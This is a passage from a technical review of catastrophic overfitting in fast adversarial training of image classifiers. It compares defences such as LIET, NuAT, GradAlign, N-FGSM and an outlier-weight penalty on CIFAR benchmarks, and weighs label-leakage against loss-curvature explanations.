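Pan and Yao measured almost the same accuracy, 49.99%, for LIET under AutoAttack at 8/255. At 16/255, LIET matched PGD under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy was 18 points lower.

LIET's developers report that ablation studies, which test the method's components separately, confirm that it is effective. The comparison with FGSM-PGI also favours their explanation. Both methods penalise inconsistent outputs, but FGSM-PGI reuses old perturbations, which could preserve a label signal, and it collapsed at 16/255. However, neither LIET nor N-FGSM clips its perturbations at that budget, and N-FGSM reached 22.50% without any step designed to remove label information. Larger, noisier perturbations could therefore account for most of LIET's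 robustness at 16/255.

At 8/255, the consistency term is the more likely reason for LIET's success, since the grey-square patterns contained almost no transferable label information. The term's weight λ was 100 on CIFAR-10, so a divergence of 0.01 would add 1 to the loss. According to LIET's pseudocode, the term is meant to smooth the loss surface, which is the remedy proposed under the rival view.

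A simple control would add or subtract the pattern of a randomly chosen class. If this prevented collapse equally well, the benefit would not come from removing information about the correct label.

### Making the network respond alike to clean and perturbed images

A consistency penalty leaves the label information in the perturbation but discourages the network from using it. If the network's outputs for the clean and perturbed images are identical, the perturbation cannot help it identify the class.

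The 2024 paper *Catastrophic Overfitting* applied this idea inside the network. The researchers switched off the few channels of a collapsed network that responded most to attacks, which were the same for different images, and then tested the network on attacks computed before the change. Accuracy on the attacked images rose, and clean accuracy changed only slightly. They concluded that the attack overrides the information from the photograph without destroying it. This is weak evidence about label reading, because the channels that let a strong attack mislead the network may not identify the correct label under FGSM.

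Their regulariser limits the differences at a chosen layer:

$$R=\frac{\alpha}{NHW}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big\lVert M_k(x+\delta)-M_k(x+\delta_0)\big\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $M_k$ is the output of channel k, a grid of H × W values, and N is the number of channels. The starting noise is δ₀ and the final perturbation is δ. Zhao and colleagues later described the method as making predictions consistent between clean and adversarial examples, but the formula in the 2024 paper compares intermediate features. It uses the noisy starting image because the program has already computed that image's features for the attack.

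The researchers tried the penalty at five places in ResNet-18, training at 12/255. It prevented collapse only at the second, with α at 200 or more. At the first, an α of 400 or more stopped the network from learning anything. This gives some support to the idea that a particular pathway matters, since a penalty that merely smoothed the network might also work closer to the output.

Strengthening the penalty by raising α from 200 to 1,000 lowered clean accuracy from 74.08% to 71.30%, while accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255 rose only from 19.72% to 20.97%. Zhao and colleagues point out that misclassified clean images also weaken the method. If the network mistakes a clean cat for a dog, matching the two outputs can reinforce the error.

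#### Consistency as smoothing

Pan interprets a penalty on the difference between the clean and adversarial outputs as an estimate of the network's slope. Dividing the change in output by the length of the perturbation gives the average slope along it, so the penalty discourages steep changes. On this interpretation, the penalty could prevent catastrophic overfitting even if the perturbation contained no label information.

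But the penalty compares only the two ends of the step. In the earlier example, both networks made errors partway along it. Network A's margin ended where it began, so an endpoint penalty on the margin would be zero. Network B's margin ended higher, so the penalty would discourage that change. The penalty can therefore stop a network from gaining anything from the perturbation while leaving errors in between.

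This may be why consistency penalties do not reliably prevent collapse. FGSM-MEP has one such penalty and still collapsed at 16/255. Pan tested a method with two penalties in four unguarded runs at 8/255, and two of the runs collapsed. Results for NuAT, an older method that penalises the differences across a whole batch, depend heavily on the set-up. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues recorded three stable runs and 18.06% accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas LIET's developers recorded 0.13%.

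Pan also warns against comparing the adversarial image with the attack's starting point. In Pan's tests, this comparison flattened the gradient the attack relied on, which caused gradient masking and destroyed robustness. The 2024 regulariser uses that starting point, yet in Zhao and colleagues' tests it was stable in all three runs with FGSM-RS and all three with FGSM-MEP. One difference is that FGSM-RS and FGSM-MEP also train the network to classify the adversarial image correctly. Pan's method computes its classification loss only on clean images, so it depends entirely on the consistency terms for robustness.

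### Suppressing outlier weights

Zhao and colleagues look for the label-reading pathway in the weights. They suspect that the outliers in a collapsed network, the weights far from their layer's average, form most of the pathway that responds to the attack, so they penalise such weights during training:

$$L_{\text{reg}}=\sum_l\sum_{w\in W_l}\exp\!\left(\frac{|w-\bar w_l|}{\bar w_l+\alpha}-\eta\right)|w-\bar w_l| .$$

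The sum covers the weights $W_l$ of every convolutional layer l, and $\bar w_l$ is the average absolute weight in that layer. The constant α = 0.00001 prevents division by zero. The setting η = 10 determines how far a weight can deviate before the penalty becomes severe.

In a layer with an average absolute weight of 0.01, a weight of 0.02 adds about 0.0000012 to the penalty, while a weight of 0.13 adds 0.89, roughly 700,000 times as much. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises the square of each weight, would penalise the larger weight only 42 times as much, so it has to restrain many normal weights to restrain a few extreme ones.

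The printed formula also treats positive and negative weights differently, because it subtracts an average of absolute values from a signed weight. In the same layer, a weight of −0.13 would add 7.6 to the penalty, not 0.89. Zhao and colleagues do not explain this asymmetry.

#### Comparison with simpler methods

Zhao and colleagues ran the new penalty, weight decay and clipping three times each. Weight decay failed late in training. Clipping, which forces extreme weights back to a limit, helped somewhat, but training was unstable, a collapse could return at any time, and robustness was slightly lower. Training with the penalty was stable throughout.

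The next table shows results at the end of training on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. Every method in it was stable in all three runs.

| Method | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS with the 2024 regulariser | 73.82% | 34.76% | 15.82% |
| FGSM-RS with the outlier penalty | 74.84% | 36.21% | 15.70% |
| FGSM-MEP with the 2024 regulariser | 64.20% | 39.26% | 22.40% |
| FGSM-MEP with the outlier penalty | 65.33% | 40.06% | 22.21% |
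| NuAT | 75.29% | 34.85% | 18.06% |

The outlier penalty gave about one point higher clean accuracy than the 2024 regulariser and almost the same accuracy under AutoAttack. The choice between FGSM-RS and FGSM-MEP mattered much more than the choice of penalty.

The threshold needs tuning, because the penalty also restrained normal weights and harmed performance when the threshold was too low, and left the outliers in place when it was too high. Zhao and colleagues call the setting they varied β. Their formula contains no β, but its effects match those of η.

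#### Where the penalty stops working

Zhao and colleagues also tried the penalty on unlearnable examples, whose perturbations lead a network to ignore the photographs. They added one perturbation per class to the CIFAR-10 training images and measured accuracy on clean images:

| Size of the added perturbation | Outlier penalty | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 86.71% | 17.50% | 86.95% |
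| 6/255 | 86.48% | 10.05% | 86.89% |
| 8/255 | 46.57% | 9.85% | 86.32% |

At the two smaller sizes, the penalty worked about as well as adversarial training and took 15.5 minutes, compared with 36.8 for adversarial training. These experiments are some of the best evidence that the penalty can remove a network's dependence on label information, because the researchers added that information themselves and used no attack during training.

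Zhao and colleagues explain that the method fails at 8/255 because a network can associate a larger perturbation with its label directly, without any outlier weights. When they put no limit on perturbation size, they found no outliers and the penalty had no effect. Suppressing outliers therefore blocks one way of using label information, but a network could still collapse by using another.

The rival view would also explain the penalty's success in FGSM training. Large weights can amplify small changes to the image, as the dominant filter did in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's small network, so restraining them should keep the loss closer to linear. The penalty could also help on Pan's account, because it depends directly on the weights and could resist a drift that barely changes the ordinary training loss. Running the random-label test on networks trained with and without the penalty would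 show whether the penalty reduces their use of the label.

### Perturbing the weights during training

Lin et al. also looked for shortcuts inside the network, but they disturbed the weights instead of penalising extreme values. They added random changes to the weights of layers 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17, one layer at a time, and measured how the loss changed before, during and after a collapse. The early layers became distorted sooner and more severely, while the later ones were relatively insensitive.

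This is compatible with Pan's finding that the weights changed somewhat more in the later layers, because a small change in a sensitive layer can have more effect than a large change elsewhere. It is harder to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' attempts to repair the FGSM-RS network, in which retraining only the early layers never worked.

Lin et al. attribute the collapse to pseudo-robust shortcuts, which let a network classify FGSM examples correctly without becoming robust in general. Their method, Layer-Aware Adversarial Weight Perturbation (LAP), perturbs the weights during training by amounts adapted to each layer. Adversarial weight perturbation generally shifts the weights in a direction that raises the loss and trains the network to perform well despite the shift. A shortcut that depends on precise weight values should then stop being useful. LAP does not depend on the shortcut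 using label information, so it would also apply to a shortcut based on gradient masking.

LAP probably also smooths the network's response to images. Shifting the first layer's weights changes that layer's output, much as perturbing the pixels does. If the later layers become robust to the weight shifts, they may also be robust to pixel perturbations.

LAP fits less well with Pan's theory of drift. Pan found that the training loss barely changes along the path to the collapsed weights, whereas an adversarial weight perturbation moves the weights in a direction that raises the loss quickly, so it would be unlikely to follow that path. If LAP still prevents collapse, either it works indirectly, perhaps through smoothing, or the drift is not the whole cause.

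Zhao and colleagues argue that requiring all the weights to be robust makes it harder for the network to fit clean images. They cite LAP's published result of 63.73% clean accuracy and 19.55% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. Their own penalty with FGSM-RS had 11 points higher clean accuracy but was about four points less robust. They did not retrain LAP, so differences in the training set-up may account for part of the gap.

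## What the record of the defences says about the two views

The record of the defences does not clearly favour either view. Methods from both sides prevent collapse in some settings and fail in others, and either view can explain most of the successes. Published scores are also hard to compare because they come from different networks and training schedules.

### The FastAT benchmark

Pan and Yao built the FastAT benchmark to remove those differences. They reimplemented every method in one codebase and allowed no extra or synthetic training images. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and PreActResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, all with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Every run lasted 100 epochs and used a weight decay of 0.0005 and label smoothing of 0.4, which spreads 40% of the target probability evenly across the classes. For the final test, they used the checkpoint with the highest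 PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images.

The table gives the average accuracy under AutoAttack over three runs, with the standard deviation.

| Training method | Main idea | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuAT | Similar outputs for clean and perturbed images | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 14.41 ± 3.29% |
| LIET | Remove label information | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 26.64 ± 0.13% |
| FGSM-PGI | Start from earlier perturbations | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 26.29 ± 0.16% |
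| GradAlign | Keep the loss close to linear | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 25.37 ± 0.14% |
| N-FGSM | Strong noise, no clipping | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 24.86 ± 0.46% |
| N-AAER | Penalise steps that lower the loss | 47.38 ± 0.18% | 22.74 ± 1.17% |
| FGSM-RS | Random start | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 21.42 ± 2.24% |
| Plain FGSM | No defence | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 16.62 ± 0.54% |
| ELLE | Keep the loss close to linear | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 21.21 ± 2.37% |
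| PGD | Several attack steps | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 21.44 ± 0.23% |
| PGD with averaged weights | Several attack steps | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 26.90 ± 0.17% |

LIET's two-point lead over GradAlign on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that removing label information helps, because NuAT and FGSM-PGI scored within about 0.1 points of LIET and neither has a step designed to remove it. All three methods penalise differences between the network's outputs, which is a simpler explanation for their similar scores. N-AAER appears to be the abnormal-example penalty added to N-FGSM, and it did slightly worse than N-FGSM alone.

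Pan and Yao also helped develop LIET, so they may have known better how to get good results from it than from the other methods. They have released their code and settings, so others can check.

Weight averaging seems to matter more than the choice between most of these defences. Pan and Yao write that they used it for every method, but they also list PGD training without it, and the two PGD scores differ by 6.2 points. LIET leads N-FGSM by only 2.2 points. It is therefore fairer to compare the fast methods with PGD with averaged weights, which none of them beats on CIFAR-10.

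### Collapses that the scores hide

A method can collapse in every run and still score fairly well in this benchmark. Plain FGSM scored 37.28%, but when Pan repeated the training under the same protocol, FGSM collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 with all three random seeds. Pan attributes the benchmark score to the averaged weights, which lose their robustness later than the current weights or not at all. Selecting the best checkpoint then keeps one saved before the averaged weights fail.

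In the benchmark's released training curves, the averaged weights survived most of the CIFAR-10 collapses that Pan found, but failed in all nine collapsed CIFAR-100 runs that Pan could identify. A ranking of final scores therefore measures how robust the best saved network was, and only partly whether the defence prevented a collapse.

ELLE's standard deviation of 25 points suggests that one of its three runs failed. If the other two were about equal, they scored roughly 47% under AutoAttack and the failed run scored about 3%. By the same calculation, the failed run scored about 47% under PGD-10 and 37% under 50-step PGD. That would be severe gradient masking, which a selection rule based on PGD-10 could not detect.

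This failure is weak evidence against keeping the loss linear, since GradAlign has the same aim and was stable in the benchmark. Teymourian and colleagues describe ELLE as preventing catastrophic overfitting even with large budgets and longer training. The weight of its penalty may matter. They used 1,000 in all their experiments, following the recommendation for the CIFAR datasets, and warn that too large a value can make the network's weights overflow.

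### GradAlign's collapse at 16/255

He and colleagues found much stronger evidence of label reading at 16/255 than at 8/255, so results at the larger budget should be more informative. Zhao and colleagues compared several defences at 16/255, training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 three times with each. The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at two points, the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy and the end of training.

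| Method | Best checkpoint | End of training | Stable runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 12.63% | 0.00% | 0 of 3 |
| GradAlign | 17.02% | 0.00% | 0 of 3 |
| ZeroGrad | 12.07% | 10.87% | 3 of 3 |
| FGSM-RS with the outlier penalty | 15.72% | 15.70% | 3 of 3 |
| NuAT | 18.43% | 18.06% | 3 of 3 |

The ranking depends on which checkpoint is evaluated. GradAlign would beat the outlier penalty under the benchmark's rule for choosing a checkpoint, but the GradAlign model has no robustness left at the end of training.

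In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's runs at this budget, GradAlign was stable when the penalty was strong enough, but those runs lasted only 30 epochs. A weaker penalty or longer training could therefore explain the failures that Zhao and colleagues saw.

These failures count against the linearity account only if gradient alignment stayed high in the collapsed networks, since they would then have collapsed for some other reason. Zhao and colleagues do not report the alignment, so the penalty may instead have failed to maintain it. The collapse does not favour the label account either, because the final network was 70.86% accurate on clean images and 69.51% on FGSM examples, so the perturbation did not raise overall accuracy on test images.

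ZeroGrad's stability is just as hard to interpret, because dropping the smallest gradients both shortens the step and removes part of any label signal. It was also the least robust of the three stable methods in the table.

Sivashankar (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, independently experimented with a simple network and concluded that high local linearity might be sufficient to prevent a collapse but is not necessary. If this also holds for larger networks, a defence could work without keeping the loss close to linear. That would not show that the defence works by removing label information.

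### Experiments designed to separate the explanations

As well as comparing scores, He and colleagues tested changes to the training whose effects they could predict from their account. One was a change to the attack's starting point. Some researchers had argued that a better start produces more effective adversarial examples and so helps prevent a collapse. He and colleagues predicted that a better start would not be enough at a large budget, because the final step would still add label information for the network to recognise.

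The network that they trained with a seven-step PGD start at 16/255 did eventually collapse for good, which supports the prediction.

However, a highly curved loss could produce the same result. In the earlier made-up example, the loss changed by 4k(1 − k) along the FGSM step and peaked halfway. PGD would start the attack near that peak. A full-length step from just before the peak, clipped to the budget, would end at k = 1, where the loss is no higher than on the clean image. The final step can therefore undo the increase in loss from the first seven, even if the network ignores the label.

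#### Comparing gradients at different points

He and colleagues also tried a variant of GradAlign that compares the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at the FGSM example instead of at a noisy image, and the network still collapsed. They explain that the network can use the self-information in the FGSM example, which the penalty no longer excludes. But they report this result in one sentence and give no accuracies.

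Curvature offers another explanation. Suppose that the loss changes by

$$4k-12k^2+8k^3$$

along the FGSM step. Its slope is 4 at both ends, so a penalty that compares only those two slopes finds no problem. Yet the loss peaks about a fifth of the way along, and the full step leaves it unchanged. A random point within the budget is more likely to reveal such a bend, so the linearity account could also predict that GradAlign works better with noise.

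The result also seems to conflict with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, in which CURE was stable at 16/255. CURE compares gradients at the same two points, but it also penalises changes in their size, while He and colleagues describe aligning gradients, which usually concerns only direction. That difference might explain the conflict, and so might the lack of weight decay in He and colleagues' training. Until someone tests both penalties in the same set-up, the failed alignment is weak evidence for either view.

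#### Collapse with several steps

In the multi-step runs by He and colleagues at 16/255, with the number of steps fixed, robust accuracy first rose as the steps became longer, because the attack found more errors. With still longer steps it fell, at first through ordinary overfitting and eventually through a collapse.

He et al. had expected self-fitting to occur with several steps too, but a long step relies on a linear approximation, just as FGSM does. At a budget of 16/255, a step of 12/255 covers three quarters of the distance from the clean image to the edge of the budget, so the approximation could easily be wrong if the loss curves sharply. Small steps would avoid both problems.

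The scoring of these runs may also overstate how often training failed. Each run's score was its lowest robust accuracy in the second half of training, so a network that briefly lost its robustness and then recovered would get the same low score as one that collapsed permanently.

### N-FGSM and the need for regularisation

N-FGSM is a more serious challenge to He and colleagues' argument that improving the attack's starting point cannot prevent a collapse without regularisation. N-FGSM adds no penalty to the loss, yet de Jorge and colleagues found that it avoided collapse across a wide range of budgets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

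When tested as a competing method in the LIET paper, the method also worked at 16/255, the budget at which the PGD start failed.

Both the stronger noise and the lack of clipping appear to matter. In tests at 8/255, de Jorge and colleagues found that clipping lowered robustness, and lowered it more when the noise was stronger. Clipping removes part of the FGSM step, which makes the perturbation more like pure noise. Even without clipping, they needed noise larger than the budget to prevent collapse in every setting, and noise of up to twice the budget usually worked well.

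He and colleagues could reply that strong noise is itself a form of regularisation. De Jorge and colleagues concluded that the noise implicitly regularises the loss, after finding that N-FGSM produced a smooth loss surface similar to GradAlign's. This reading would reconcile the two papers, but it would make the original claim hard to test, because no such experiment could prove it wrong if every starting point that prevents collapse counts as regularisation.

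The noise probably does not work by masking a fixed label signal. Suppose a network has learned the pattern of signs in a perturbation and detects it by multiplying each of the 3,072 pixel values by the matching sign and adding the results. A full FGSM step contributes 3,072ε to this sum, while random noise of up to 2ε per pixel typically contributes about 64ε. Even a filter that covers only 27 values would receive 27ε from the step and about 6ε from the noise.

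Noise could still disrupt label reading by making the pattern for the same image and label less consistent, as a random start may do. Adding N-FGSM's noise only after the attack has computed its gradient would separate this effect from simple masking, but it would also change how well the attack works.

### Why a ranking cannot decide between the views

Each side can explain the other's successful defences. He et al. argue that a clean image and its noisy version look similar but differ greatly in self-information. They say GradAlign works because it makes the gradients for the two images agree, which stops the network from relying on self-information. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) explains the same kinds of defence through curvature. In that account, better starting points reduce the effect of non-linearity and regularisation flattens the loss,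 so both help FGSM find better adversarial examples.

A newer loss shows how closely the two effects can be connected. In *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, You and Lee (2025) replace the usual adversarial loss with

$$L_{\text{clean}}+d\cdot g+\tfrac14\lVert d\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here d is the change in the network's class scores caused by the perturbation, and g is the gradient of the clean loss with respect to those scores. The result is never smaller than the usual adversarial loss, so making it small also limits that loss. In experiments by You and Lee, it made existing fast methods more robust, and their measurements suggest that a smoother loss surface was the reason.

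The last term penalises any large response to the perturbation, so it would discourage a network from inferring the label from it, but it would also flatten the loss. The middle term rewards changes that favour the correct class. For an image on which two classes each have a probability of 0.5, the last two terms together are lowest when the perturbation raises the correct class's score by 1 and lowers the other's by 1. The loss can therefore reward modest help from the perturbation while making the loss surface smoother overall.

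The same ambiguity affects the strongest recent results. Pan's method, which resets the weights when robustness drops, reached 50.45% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet, higher than every fast method in the benchmark. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, it never reset the weights in these runs, so its consistency penalties explain the scores there. These penalties are meant to smooth the network, but they would also make label information less useful.

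The finished networks provide little further evidence. Pan compared 16 robust models by which of 500 images they classified correctly under AutoAttack. The comparison used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two orderings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ between pairs of models was 0.82, compared with 0.386 for a collapsed network. Most of this agreement probably reflects how hard the images are in general, since a comparison based on clean images gave 0.79. Still, it suggests that defences with different aims produce networks that are robust on largely the same images.
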